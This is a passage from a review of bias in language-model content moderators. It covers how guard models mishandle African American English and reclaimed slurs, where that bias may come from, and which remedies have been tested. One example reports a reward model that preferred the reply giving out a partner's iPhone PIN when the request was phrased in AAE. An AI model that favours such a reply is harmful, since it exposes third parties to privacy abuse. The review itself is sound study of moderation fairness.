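No system agreed well with the majority of annotators. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means chance agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 for the three slurs combined. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, and with the basic prompt no system was more accurate than a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been.

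WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post in the set. It classified only 37% of all the posts correctly, which implies that it also failed to flag about a dozen derogatory ones. It was built to screen requests to a chatbot, so using it on social-media posts falls outside its intended purpose. Llama Guard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates, almost always under its hate category. That category covers text that demeans people for who they are, and Chance and Chang point out that reclaimed uses don't fit that description.

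The systems agreed least with the annotators on the n-word, where nearly every system had a negative kappa and the best reached 0.04. Chance and Chang see this as a failure that affects Black users most. But the annotators themselves agreed no better than chance on which uses of the n-word were reclaimed, so their majority vote is an unreliable standard. The systems' agreement with the annotators also rises and falls with the annotators' agreement with one another, and both are highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word. Unreliable labels could therefore explain much of the difference between slurs, but not why WildGuard flagged nearly all of the 300 posts, because that count doesn't depend on the labels.

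Chance and Chang report labels and written explanations from OpenAI's endpoint, but the endpoint returns only scores and flags, so it isn't clear what produced the text. The scores are easier to interpret. Many reclaimed posts scored high for harassment or hate, while many derogatory uses of the b-word scored near zero for hate.

A second prompt told the general-purpose models to assume an in-group author and gave definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 improved, but Llama 3.1 and the WildChat model got worse. The prompt added the author's group and the definitions together, so the experiment can't show whether stating the author's group helped. All eight systems date from 2024 or earlier, so the experiment also doesn't cover the leading models of 2026.

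### When nobody can check who wrote a post

The in-group prompts describe a situation that moderators seldom face. A platform may have a username, a profile picture and some old posts, but it rarely knows a user's race, gender or sexuality. Dorn and colleagues acknowledge that establishing a speaker's identity is sometimes impossible. The tweets they studied came from users who had listed pronouns in their profiles, which anyone can do, whatever their identity.

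A moderator that trusts such statements gives abusers an easy way around the rules. Suppose that in-group authors and impostors post texts like those in QueerReclaimLex, and that one in ten claims of membership is false. By the annotators' percentages, about 22% of the posts would be harmful, compared with 15.5% if every claim were true, and impostors would have written more than a third of the harmful ones.

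How much an impostor would gain by claiming in-group membership also depends on the model. A rough calculation from Dorn's figures suggests that GPT-3.5 flagged about 79% of the posts when the prompt identified the author as an out-group member, and at most about 59% when it identified the author as an in-group member. For LLaMA 2, the same calculation gives about 83% and 79%, so an impostor would have gained much less. The study didn't test abusive posts accompanied by a false claim of membership.

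A platform could instead use a user's other activity to estimate whether they belong to the group a slur targets. MultiPRIDE, a 2026 research competition on reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs in English, Spanish and Italian tweets, included a task for systems that use information about the tweet's author. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) trained a model to detect signs that a user belonged to the LGBTQ+ community, then combined it with a hate-speech model. On Italian and Spanish tweets, the combination did about as well as a standard classifier that didn't estimate membership.

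One weak result doesn't rule out the approach, especially since the competition's data was small and had far fewer reclaimed uses than other uses, as *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) notes. But even with an accurate system, the platform would be guessing users' sexuality, and a leak of those guesses could endanger people who keep it private.

Knowing the author's group wouldn't settle every case either. Dorn's annotators judged some in-group posts harmful, and those in Chance and colleagues' study often disagreed about posts from their own community. When the annotators in the second study considered a slur derogatory, they mostly made the same decision whoever had written it, but the author's identity was more likely to change their decision when a post used a slur with pride. The sample was too small for statistically significant results, but the pattern suggests that a moderator needs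 the author's identity mainly for posts that aren't clearly hostile.

Under Meta's written policy, whether a slur is allowed depends on how the author uses it, not on the author's identity. According to Meta's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (2025), the company allows slurs used "self-referentially or in an empowering way". In the case described there, Meta had removed an Instagram post in which a drag performer described themselves with a variant of the f-word. It restored the post after the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, raised the case.

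Such errors have continued. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) responds to a Board decision in June on five more posts, including one in which a Greek drag queen used a slur for gay men to describe himself. Out Front Magazine reported that the Board criticised Meta's "repeated errors" in applying the exception in a case about "sapatão", a Brazilian slur that lesbians have reclaimed. These cases reached the Board because users appealed, so they can't show how common the mistake is, and Meta doesn't say in its statements whether software or a person made the first decision.

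Applying a rule about how a slur is used also requires local knowledge. One appeal to the Oversight Board concerned a video that honoured Udaiya Chamar, a Dalit who resisted British rule in India. "Chamar" has long been a caste slur, but over the past decade Dalit communities have reclaimed it, and in this video it was also the man's name. A moderator that recognised the word's history could apply Meta's exception without knowing who had posted the video.

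## Where do the disparities come from?

The causes of biased moderation are better established for earlier classifiers than for language-model moderators. Dixon and colleagues, for example, reduced a classifier's bias by changing its training data. Language-model moderators go through more stages of training. Developers first train a model to predict text from a vast collection of web pages and other documents (pretraining), then usually train it on people's preferences between answers. To make a guard model, they also train it on texts labelled safe or unsafe. Bias could enter at any of these stages, or through the people who write the labels.

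Most of the evidence about what causes bias in language-model moderators is conjectural, meaning that the link to moderation is inferred from how models learn. Evidence is correlational if researchers only found the suspected cause and the bias together, and experimental if they changed the suspected stage of training and measured the effect on the model.

### Little AAE in the pretraining data

Very little of the text that language models learn from is in African American English (AAE). In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran Blodgett's dialect model over 12 open collections of pretraining text. Among the general-purpose collections, the share of documents classed as AAE ranged from 0.007% in RedPajama to 0.18% in the relatively lightly filtered RedPajama-v2. In FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational text, it was 0.0009%.

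Blodgett's dialect model also made many mistakes. Three native AAE speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the texts it had picked out of C4, a widely used collection of web text. They found recognisable AAE in 45% of the texts the model had rated 50% to 60% likely to be AAE, but in only 23% of those it had rated at least 90% likely. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The true share of AAE documents is therefore probably even lower, although the count also leaves out AAE passages in documents that are mostly in Standard American English (SAE). The model was trained on tweets, so its poor results on web pages don't directly undermine the studies that used it on tweets.

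Some of the scarcity comes from the way developers clean the text. C4 is available with and without a block list that removes pages containing certain words. The counts from Deas and colleagues imply that the list removed about 37% of the documents classed as AAE but less than 8% of all documents. Two of the guard models that Stranisci and colleagues tested often gave the same result as a list of sexual words that is also used to clean pretraining data. The same vocabulary could therefore count against AAE writers both when developers clean the pretraining data and when a guard model screens a post.

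Developers also use automatic filters that score pages for language, toxicity or quality. Deas and colleagues tested 16 of them on pages from RedPajama-v2, and 13 were more likely to remove AAE pages than SAE pages. This is limited evidence of dialect bias, because they counted a page as AAE if the dialect model gave AAE a probability of at least 80%, and in C4 most such pages contained no AAE. Some filters may have been rightly removing lists of search terms. The AAE pages were also about a third shorter on average, which could have affected their scores.

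A second test used better examples of AAE. Of the 16 filters, 11 were more likely to keep transcripts of real AAE conversations than tweets or hip-hop lyrics. But the test had no SAE conversations for comparison, so it can't show whether the filters treat everyday AAE worse than everyday SAE.

Much of the AAE that remains in C4 poorly reflects how people speak. About 12% of the documents classed as AAE shared a sequence of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. Among texts with AAE features, annotators thought 51% were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker, including company posts that imitated the dialect to sell products. They also rated 24.5% as stereotyping, but their agreement on that question was no better than chance, so that figure is unreliable.

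These findings suggest that pretraining could cause moderation errors in two ways. A model pretrained on little AAE may misinterpret it, which could lead it to flag harmless posts or miss abuse. If the AAE in the pretraining data comes mainly from explicit lyrics and crude imitations, the model may associate the grammar itself with offensive content, which would mostly cause false positives.

Both explanations are conjectural. Deas and colleagues measured the data but not the behaviour of models trained on it, and the training data for GPT-4o and Llama 3 isn't public. Models also don't always reproduce the associations in their training data. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* describes a classifier trained on only the third of Founta's tweets that were easiest to learn. Swearing correlated more strongly with the "toxic" label in those tweets (0.77) than in the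 full dataset (0.67). Yet this classifier wrongly flagged fewer tweets with swear words than one trained on the full dataset, and was less accurate overall.

### Reward models and dialect

Developers often use a reward model to train a chatbot on people's preferences. They show annotators two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. The reward model learns from many such choices to give any reply a score, and the developers then adjust the chatbot so that it produces higher-scoring replies. If r(x, y) is the score for reply y to prompt x, the reward model is right about a pair when:

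r(x, preferred reply) > r(x, rejected reply)

Its accuracy is the share of pairs for which this holds. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the chatbot on the pairs without a separate reward model. Researchers can still calculate a score from how much more probable the training made a reply:

Score(x, y) = log(probability of y after DPO ÷ probability of y before DPO)

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models of both kinds on 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test set, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. They converted the prompts and replies to AAE using 20 rules of its grammar and pronunciation. All 17 models were less accurate on the AAE versions, by four percentage points on average and seven at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

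The reward models were sometimes too lenient with AAE prompts and sometimes too strict. One model preferred the reply that refused when a request for a partner's iPhone PIN was in SAE, but preferred the reply that gave the number when the request was in AAE ("What my partner iPhone PIN?"). Another preferred a sympathetic answer about where to euthanise a sick dog when the question was in SAE, but a refusal when it was in AAE. A moderator with similar weaknesses would both miss abuse and flag harmless posts.

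The evidence that reward models are biased against AAE is mixed. On the converted text, all 17 models scored SAE replies higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But Mire and colleagues also tested the models on 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions. On those pairs, six models scored SAE significantly higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no clear difference. The lower AAE scores on the converted text may therefore be partly due to its unnatural wording, which AAE speakers had rated only 3 out of 5 for naturalness in an earlier study of the pronunciation rules. The human-written pairs are also limited as evidence because they are mostly tweets with no prompt, unlike the text reward models normally score.

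Mire and colleagues' findings about reward models are only indirect evidence about guard models. A reward model compares an assistant's possible replies, while a guard decides whether a text breaks a policy. Mire and colleagues also didn't use the reward models' scores to train a chatbot or a moderator, so they couldn't tell whether the bias would carry over to either.

Some guards may never have gone through preference training. Inan and colleagues built the original Llama Guard on a Llama 2 model that they describe as pretrained, and which gave only malformed answers when they asked it for verdicts without further training. It was probably the base model rather than the chat version. If so, preference training can't explain that guard's errors. Preference training matters more for prompted moderators such as GPT-4, which are chat models. Experiments have found that reward models are less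 accurate on text converted to AAE, but the claim that this makes moderators unfair to AAE speakers is conjecture.

### Dialect prejudice after preference training

Preference training may also hide a prejudice without removing it. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024) compared what language models associate with African Americans as a named group with what they associate with text in AAE. According to Haq and Saldías, the models were comparatively positive when a prompt mentioned race but negative when only the dialect implied it. The gap was especially large in newer models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

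A plausible explanation is that annotators penalised openly racist replies, so the models learned to avoid them, while nothing in the training corrected the associations with AAE. In Törnberg's 2026 results, dialect affected the models' judgements far more than names did, which fits this account. But the evidence about the role of human feedback is correlational, because newer models also differ from older ones in size and pretraining data.

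A negative view of a speaker also doesn't necessarily lead to more flags. Haq and Saldías suggest that the chatbots they tested rarely refused requests in AAE because safety training had taught them to react mainly to explicit words about identity.

*The Root Shapes the Fruit* (2024) compares bias against transgender and non-binary people in models before and after DPO. If a model already tended to produce text that didn't respect people's gender, DPO could make this worse. The DPO-trained models also kept biased preferences from their base models. Comparing a model with its own earlier version is better evidence than comparing GPT-4 with an unrelated older model, because fewer other things differ. However, the study examines the text that models write and prefer, so its relevance to moderation is still an inference.

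### Who labelled the guards' training data?

People assigned the safe and unsafe labels for both Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. The Meta red-teamers who labelled Llama Guard's data weren't necessarily experts in African American English (AAE) or in how members of a group talk about themselves. The main text of the Llama Guard paper by Inan and colleagues doesn't describe the labellers' backgrounds or report any test of fairness by identity group or dialect.

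The training texts are another possible source of error. The red team labelled just over half of the prompts safe, but these are requests to an assistant, which differ from jokes between friends on social media. A guard trained on them could misjudge such jokes even if every label were correct.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) relied mainly on artificial text in *ShieldGemma*. Google's Gemini model generated 100,000 examples, and a second round added 20,000 that were more varied or more difficult. Another 14,000 came from Anthropic's data. Labelling everything would have been expensive, so the team reduced the collection to 15,000 examples and used 10,500 of them for training. Three human raters judged each example, and the majority decided its label.

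Unlike Inan's team, Zeng and colleagues tried to prevent identity bias during training. A language model found identity terms in the labelled examples and swapped them for others in the same category, such as one nationality for another. People removed the bad substitutions, and each new example kept the label of the original. This teaches the guard to label a text the same way whichever group it names. The categories were gender, race, ethnicity, sexual orientation and religion. They did not include dialect or disability, although ShieldGemma's hate policy treats disability as a protected characteristic.

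The ShieldGemma paper reports no error rates by identity group, so it doesn't show how well the identity swaps worked. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the model may still change its verdict when the group changes, and they say such discrepancies often come from bias in the pretraining data. They cite a study of biases in human and model judges but report no test of Gemma's pretraining data, so their explanation is conjecture.

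### How a guard can copy an earlier model's errors

Developers can save money by having an existing language model label the training data for a new guard. The guard then learns to predict that model's labels, including the mistaken ones.

Suppose the older model labels 10,000 harmless posts, 1,000 of them in AAE. It wrongly marks 100 of the AAE posts unsafe (10%) and 180 of the other 9,000 (2%). During training, the guard is penalised whenever it correctly passes one of these 280 posts. If the 180 errors have nothing in common, the guard can't learn a rule that predicts them and will mostly pass similar posts in future. But if the 100 AAE posts share features such as "finna" or a missing "is", the guard can learn to treat those features as signs of unsafe text. It might then still flag 10% of harmless AAE posts but only 1% of the others, which would make it more biased than the older model.

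Testing the guard against labels from the same source would hide the problem, as it does with biased annotators. Using several models to write the labels, as Foo and Khoo did for LionGuard, helps if the models make different mistakes, but they may all misread the same dialect.

Copying labels can't explain the errors of Llama Guard or ShieldGemma, since people labelled their data. But an older model did influence which examples ShieldGemma's raters saw. Zeng and colleagues had the first Gemma model estimate the probability p that each text broke a policy, and calculated:

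Margin = |p − 0.5|

They mostly selected examples with a small margin, where Gemma was unsure. They also included some with a large margin, in case Gemma was confidently wrong, but kept only 10% of these. If Gemma was sure that a harmless phrase was hateful, the raters would seldom have had the chance to correct it. Whether this happened is unknown, so this cause is conjectural too.

### Whose judgements do the models match?

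If annotators from one group write most of the labels, a model may learn that group's view of what is offensive. Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *NLPositionality* with 300 examples from Dynahate, a hate-speech dataset. They asked 484 volunteers from many countries to judge the examples, averaged each demographic group's answers, and correlated the averages with the dataset's labels and several systems' outputs. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement in ranking and spacing, and 0 means no linear relationship.

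| Annotators | Judgements collected | Dynahate labels | Perspective | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,831 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Black | 287 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Asian | 644 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Latino | 239 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

Dynahate's labels matched white volunteers' judgments best, and its original annotators were mostly white, young and British. GPT-4 correlated almost equally with white and Black volunteers, and Perspective matched white volunteers least of the four groups in the table. Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets and models generally align with white, Western and college-educated people, but these figures don't support their conclusion about race for GPT-4 in hate-speech detection.

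Some of the gap between the correlations of 0.69 and 0.56 could also come from the number of judgements per example. The study collected about six from white volunteers but only about one from Black volunteers. An average of six opinions is less erratic than a single opinion, so it will usually correlate better with anything it is related to.

Other studies used POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 judgements from a demographically representative sample of Americans. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) used it to re-examine an existing set of Reddit comments rated for offensiveness. The original ratings correlated strongly with those of white participants but only at 0.41 with those of other racial groups. A classifier trained on the original ratings would therefore learn a standard closer to white participants' views.

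Sun, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning with Whom?*, found that offensiveness and politeness ratings from four language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, best matched those of white people and women. In a later version of the work, *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, most of the nine models tested were again closer to white participants. But Black and Asian participants' average ratings varied more from text to text, which may be partly because those groups were smaller. Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, also found GPT-4o and Claude closer to white than to Black participants, but they used the same dataset, so their result isn't independent confirmation.

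*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, a broader analysis by Alipour, Sen and colleagues, weakens the case for race as the main explanation. It used about 220,000 judgements from five datasets. The models still matched white annotators better than Black annotators, but the size of the effect depended on the dataset. Race explained less of the variation than the difficulty of the text, how easily an annotator took offence and how much members of a group agreed with one another.

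All of this evidence is correlational, and it concerns general-purpose models rather than guards. A model could match white annotators because of its pretraining data, its preference training or the kind of text in the test. The studies also don't separate AAE from other text, so they can't show that a closer match with white annotators leads to more flags on AAE.

Experimental evidence links the bias in earlier classifiers to their training labels. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* used the GPT-3 translations described earlier to correct suspect labels on AAE training tweets. A classifier trained on the corrected labels associated AAE with toxicity less strongly. The tweets stayed the same, so the original labels must have caused part of the bias. Together with the experiment in which Sap and colleagues told annotators a tweet's likely dialect, this makes biased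 labels the best-supported cause for earlier classifiers. It is reasonable to expect the same of guard models. But a guard model starts with far more knowledge of language, so a few bad labels might affect it less, or it might start with stronger biases.

### An experiment to separate the causes

To separate the causes, researchers would need to build several versions of one guard, changing one training stage at a time. They could start with a small model whose pretraining data is public, then train one version on extra AAE conversations and posts and another on the same amount of SAE from similar sources. Next, they would put one copy of each version through preference training and leave another without it. Finally, they would use the same set of posts to turn each of the four resulting models into two guards, one trained on labels from general annotators and the other on labels from AAE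 speakers, for a total of eight guards.

All eight guards would then classify the same natural AAE posts, labelled by a separate group of AAE speakers, along with SAE posts for comparison. If the false positive rate on AAE fell from, say, 12% to 6% whenever AAE speakers wrote the training labels, regardless of the pretraining data, the labels would account for half of the false positives. If the rate fell only in guards also pretrained on extra AAE, better labels alone wouldn't be enough. The researchers would need to train each version more than once, because random differences between training runs can also change error rates by a few percentage points.

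A cheaper experiment would start from an existing base model and change only the guard's labels. It would test the annotators' influence but not that of pretraining. Researchers could also run the same posts through the base, chat and guard versions of one model to see where the gap first appears. Base models often ignore instructions, as Inan and colleagues found with Llama 2, so researchers would need to compare the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" instead of relying on a written verdict.

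None of these studies ran the full experiment on a language-model moderator. The relabelling study changed one stage of an earlier classifier, and *The Root Shapes the Fruit* follows gender bias through several stages of models that write text. For Llama Guard, even the smaller version would help show whether Meta should recruit different labellers or start from a different base model.

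## What reduces the disparities, and at what cost?

Retraining, new policy wording, higher thresholds and human review can change how a moderator treats different groups. But most published tests of these remedies report only overall accuracy or consistency, so they don't show whether the gaps between groups shrink. One exception is the study of reclaimed slurs described earlier, in which stating which group the writer belonged to and adding worked examples reduced false positives for some models.

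### Training a guard to ignore wording

Guard models often change their verdict when someone rewords a text. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tried to train this habit out of six open guards: two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian. Their method needs no human labels and has four steps:

1. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, writes several paraphrases of a text. The texts came from ToxiGen, the collection of statements about social groups.
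2. The same model compares each paraphrase with the original and discards any that changed the meaning.
3. The guard gives every remaining version a safety score p between 0 (unsafe) and 1 (safe).
4. A formula picks one target score for the whole set, and training moves each version's score towards it by reducing this loss:

Loss = mean of |p − target| over the set

Using the average score as the target made the guards very consistent, but partly by pushing them to label everything safe, and their accuracy fell. Pinneri and Louizos instead choose the target based on how the scores are spread. The target is the 75th percentile if a few versions score unusually low, the 25th if a few score unusually high, and the 40th if the spread is roughly even.

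Suppose a guard flags any sentence that scores below 0.5, and it gives five versions of a harmless sentence scores of 0.95, 0.94, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30. It flags only the last version, which is in African American English (AAE). Because the low scores are the unusual ones, the training target is 0.94, and training raises the AAE version's score toward it. But if the scores were 0.90, 0.70, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, the target would be 0.25, and the guard would learn to flag all five versions. The method uses no labels, so it can make the verdicts consistent but wrong.

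Pinneri and Louizos counted a text as flipped if at least one paraphrase got a different verdict from the original. They calculated the flip rate separately for texts the guard had rated confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe, then averaged the three rates. They measured accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot replies with human labels.

| Guard | Average flip rate before | After | Accuracy before | After |
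|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

After training, the flip rate fell by 58% on average, and accuracy rose slightly for five of the six guards. However, these averages are weak evidence about over-moderation, because fewer than 1% of the texts that the guards confidently rated safe flipped even before training. Almost all of the improvement was on texts that the guards already rated doubtful or unsafe.

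The three groups of texts also seem to change after training, because they depend on the guard's own scores. Another result in the paper shows why this is a problem. Temperature scaling, a correction that makes a model's scores more or less extreme, cut ShieldGemma's flip rate on ambiguous texts from 50% to 3%. The drop must have come from texts moving between groups, because temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5 and so can't change a verdict.

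### Would it work on dialect?

Pinneri and Louizos rewrote texts in four styles that the guards hadn't seen in training (Shakespearean, legal, melodramatic and pirate), but their main experiments didn't include AAE or any other dialect. All six guards became more consistent on confidently unsafe texts in the four styles. On confidently safe texts, which matter most for over-moderation, three improved and three got worse. Llama Guard 3 8B's flip rate rose from 6.5% to 10.0%, and Granite Guardian 8B's from 18.9% to 26.9%.

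One of their examples, a sexist remark about women and computer science rewritten with "dat" and "ain't", happens to use spellings and grammar found in AAE. Llama Guard 3 8B passed both versions before training, with scores of 0.94 and 0.90, and flagged both afterward, with scores of 0.44 and 0.40. Flagging both is arguably right, but the change also shows that a guard can become stricter without becoming less consistent.

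A method aimed at dialect would need AAE versions in the training sets, preferably written by speakers. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) comes closest to this. It uses pairs of tweets in AAE and Standard American English (SAE), and fine-tunes a model to give both versions the score it originally gave the SAE one. If that score was correct, the AAE version inherits a correct score. The study reports that the method is effective, but the scores were ratings of traits such as intelligence, politeness and aggression, so the effect on moderation is unknown. The method would also teach a moderation model to underrate abuse if the SAE version of an abusive tweet were milder than the original.

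*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tries to reduce dialect bias without retraining. The method averages the differences between a model's internal states on matched AAE and SAE texts, which gives a direction from SAE towards AAE. When the model is in use, the method shifts its internal states slightly in that direction at the four layers that most affect its preference for one dialect. The improvement was about twice that of the best alternative tested, from a set that included prompting and light fine-tuning.

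That test measured whether a model continues AAE text in AAE. In a moderator that associates AAE with aggression, moving the model's internal state further towards AAE might produce more flags. An operator could instead translate posts into SAE before moderating them, but the same paper criticises this approach for erasing the dialect. Translation can also remove evidence of abuse, such as swearing.

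### Training on broader data

If guards misjudge some groups because they were trained on too little text by or about those groups, more varied training data should help. Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues have tested this twice. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) merged ten human-labelled datasets on hate, slurs, sexism, protest and emotion, and used them to fine-tune Microsoft's Phi-4 into a guard called SafePhi. *GuardEval* (2026) merged 13 datasets with about 166,000 prompts and 64,000 replies, including jailbreak attempts and medical requests, and used them to fine-tune Google's Gemma 3 into GGuard.

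Both guards clearly beat the established systems on test data from the guards' own collections. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe text. The outside tests use five other datasets, a different set for each study.

| Test | New guard | OpenAI endpoint | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafePhi's own test data | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| SafePhi's outside tests, average | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
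| GuardEval's own test data | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| GGuard's outside tests, average | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

SafePhi does worse than both rivals on five of the six outside tests and slightly better on the sixth, HateCheck (0.85, against 0.80 and 0.84). Its earlier lead, with a score of 0.89, mostly reflects how well a model does on data like its training data.

GGuard holds up better, but its lead over OpenAI's endpoint shrinks from 0.19 to 0.08 on the outside tests, and its lead over Llama Guard shrinks from 0.22 to 0.12. Roughly half of its advantage therefore probably comes from familiarity with the test data. Some of the rest may too, because one of GuardEval's sources, MetaHate, combines more than 60 hate-speech datasets, and some of them may overlap with the outside tests. GGuard also had the top score on only two of the five outside tests. On XSTest, which checks whether systems wrongly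 react to harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama Guard scored 0.90 and GGuard 0.86.

Machlovi and colleagues also leave ShieldGemma, GGuard's closest rival, out of the comparison they stress. ShieldGemma scored 0.71 on GuardEval's prompts, well ahead of OpenAI's endpoint and Llama Guard. They excluded it from the outside tests because its scores became unreliable when one prompt contained several policies.

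Fine-tuning on GuardEval does not help every model. It lowered Phi-4's F1 on prompts from 0.76 to 0.65 for BeaverTails and from 0.86 to 0.71 for WildGuard's test set, although both datasets had contributed to the training data.

Machlovi and colleagues say that diverse data improves fairness and recommend monitoring results for each subgroup. Neither paper reports error rates by identity group or dialect, so the claim about fairness is untested.

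### Old labels in new collections

SafePhi was trained on merged datasets, which keep the mistakes of their sources, including some directly relevant to dialect and reclaimed slurs. The training data includes 35,014 texts attributed to Davidson's earlier project, 83% of them labelled unsafe. The classifier trained on that project's labels disproportionately flagged AAE tweets.

Another 36,050 texts come from a collection of Reddit comments containing slurs. Its creators had labeled derogatory and non-derogatory uses separately. When Machlovi and colleagues reduced all labels to "safe" and "unsafe", 98.2% of the comments became unsafe. Their chart of the unsafe class includes non-derogatory uses and homonyms (words that look like a slur but mean something else). A guard model trained on these labels learns to flag the word regardless of its meaning, which is the error that Dorn's and Chance's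 teams found in other models.

The test ranks systems by how well they match these same labels. In one of the paper's hard-to-moderate examples, a tweeter uses the "-a" spelling of the n-word for themselves while describing an affair they would like to have. The tweet is crude about women but attacks nobody's race. SafePhi flagged it, while Llama Guard and OpenAI's endpoint passed it, which counts as a miss under the tweet's label. Some of SafePhi's lead on its own test data could therefore come from reproducing annotators' errors. GuardEval takes 10,000 of its prompts from this earlier collection, so it probably includes some of the same labels.

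A better approach would be to keep the original distinctions and ask members of the affected groups to relabel the doubtful texts. GuardEval does part of this by keeping 106 finer categories and treating disagreement between annotators as a sign that a text is contested. But it doesn't relabel any texts, and its tests use only the safe and unsafe labels.

### Data from the people affected

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) built new data instead of merging existing datasets. The data covers ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yorùbá. Grok 3 generated scenarios set in the relevant country and wrote two harmless and two harmful prompts for each scenario. Software translated the prompts, and native speakers checked the scenarios, labels and translations.

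The harmless and harmful prompts share a scenario, so a guard can't tell them apart by subject alone. If it flags every prompt about ethnic tension, it gets half of them wrong. A similar design would suit tests of identity terms and AAE, where subject and tone often differ between groups.

Specialised guards did worse than general-purpose models. Nearly half of the guards had an F1 of 53.1% or less when judging prompts in the African languages, while the best open model, a Qwen model adapted to African languages, reached 90.6%. Llama Guard and WildGuard erred mostly by missing harmful prompts, while most of the other guards erred mostly by flagging harmless ones. Making guards more lenient would therefore help speakers whose guard flags too many harmless prompts, but harm those whose guard already misses harmful ones.

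Azime and colleagues then trained a guard with 270 million parameters on a larger, partly unchecked version of their data. It was competitive with ShieldGemma 9B, which is more than 30 times its size. This result, like LionGuard's in Singapore, suggests that local data can matter more than model size. But the guard had an advantage because the same process produced its training and test prompts, although the test scenarios were new. And because the study compares languages, it is only indirect evidence about English dialects.

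### Reasoning before the verdict

Some recent guard models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, but reasoning added little in the most careful test so far. In principle, it could help with dialect and reclaimed slurs, because a model could note that "finna" is ordinary AAE or that a writer is quoting an insult.

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained two versions of the same 1.2-billion-parameter Llama model on 127,465 conversations, one to write reasoning before its verdict and the other to write only the verdict. Their average F1 scores on 13 public test sets were nearly equal, at 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without.

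Na also trained LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters that reads a text once and returns a label. It scored 82.90, compared with 82.05 and 82.50 for two versions of GuardReasoner, which have about one and three billion parameters and reason before giving a label. LeanGuard needs roughly a hundredth of the computation. Its design is closer to Detoxify's than to Llama Guard's.

The reasoning seems to justify a decision the model has already made. When Na regenerated the guard's reasoning several times, the majority verdict differed from the original on only 5% of texts. Na suggests that existing tests may be too easy for reasoning to help, and that reasoning could still be useful for policies that require several steps. Deciding whether a slur is reclaimed may be such a case, because it depends on who is speaking, about whom and for what purpose. None of the 13 tests measures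 this, and Na reports no results by group or dialect.

LeanGuard's score fell only to about 80.6 after Na reversed 30% of the training labels at random. This tolerance for bad labels is less reassuring for AAE, because annotators' mistakes about AAE aren't random.

### Rewriting the policy

Changing the written policy takes less work than any other remedy. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes giving the model either the policy alone or the policy with examples of posts that do and don't break it. A forum could add a clause about nonstandard grammar and a few harmless AAE posts, but no published audit seems to have tested such a prompt on natural AAE.

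Chance and Chang found that definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed models' explanations more than their verdicts. Systems without a policy in the prompt couldn't be steered at all.

Telling the model that a post is in AAE may increase the disparities, although the same hint made human annotators more lenient. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* found that models' trait ratings became more biased against AAE when the prompt named the dialect. An operator who adds a note about dialect should therefore compare error rates before and after.

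Policy prompts are also fragile. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that small changes in wording or layout can alter the verdict on the same post. A forum that rewords its prompt to fix its treatment of one group might change its treatment of another without noticing. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) concludes that prompts need thorough evaluation and other safeguards.

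*Case as Judge* proposes replacing the prompt with a library of past decisions. The system finds stored cases similar enough to a new post and counts each case's label as one vote. Moderators change the policy by relabeling the cases. In principle, AAE speakers could add harmless posts that the system keeps getting wrong to the library. The benefit would depend on the software that measures similarity, which might group AAE posts with abusive ones because they share vocabulary.

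### Raising the threshold

An operator whose moderator returns scores can raise the threshold for flagging a post. Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts about gay people, of which 900 are harmless and 100 are attacks. The moderator's results at two thresholds might look like this:

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | 90 of 900 (10%) | 36 of 900 (4%) |
| Attacks caught | 80 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
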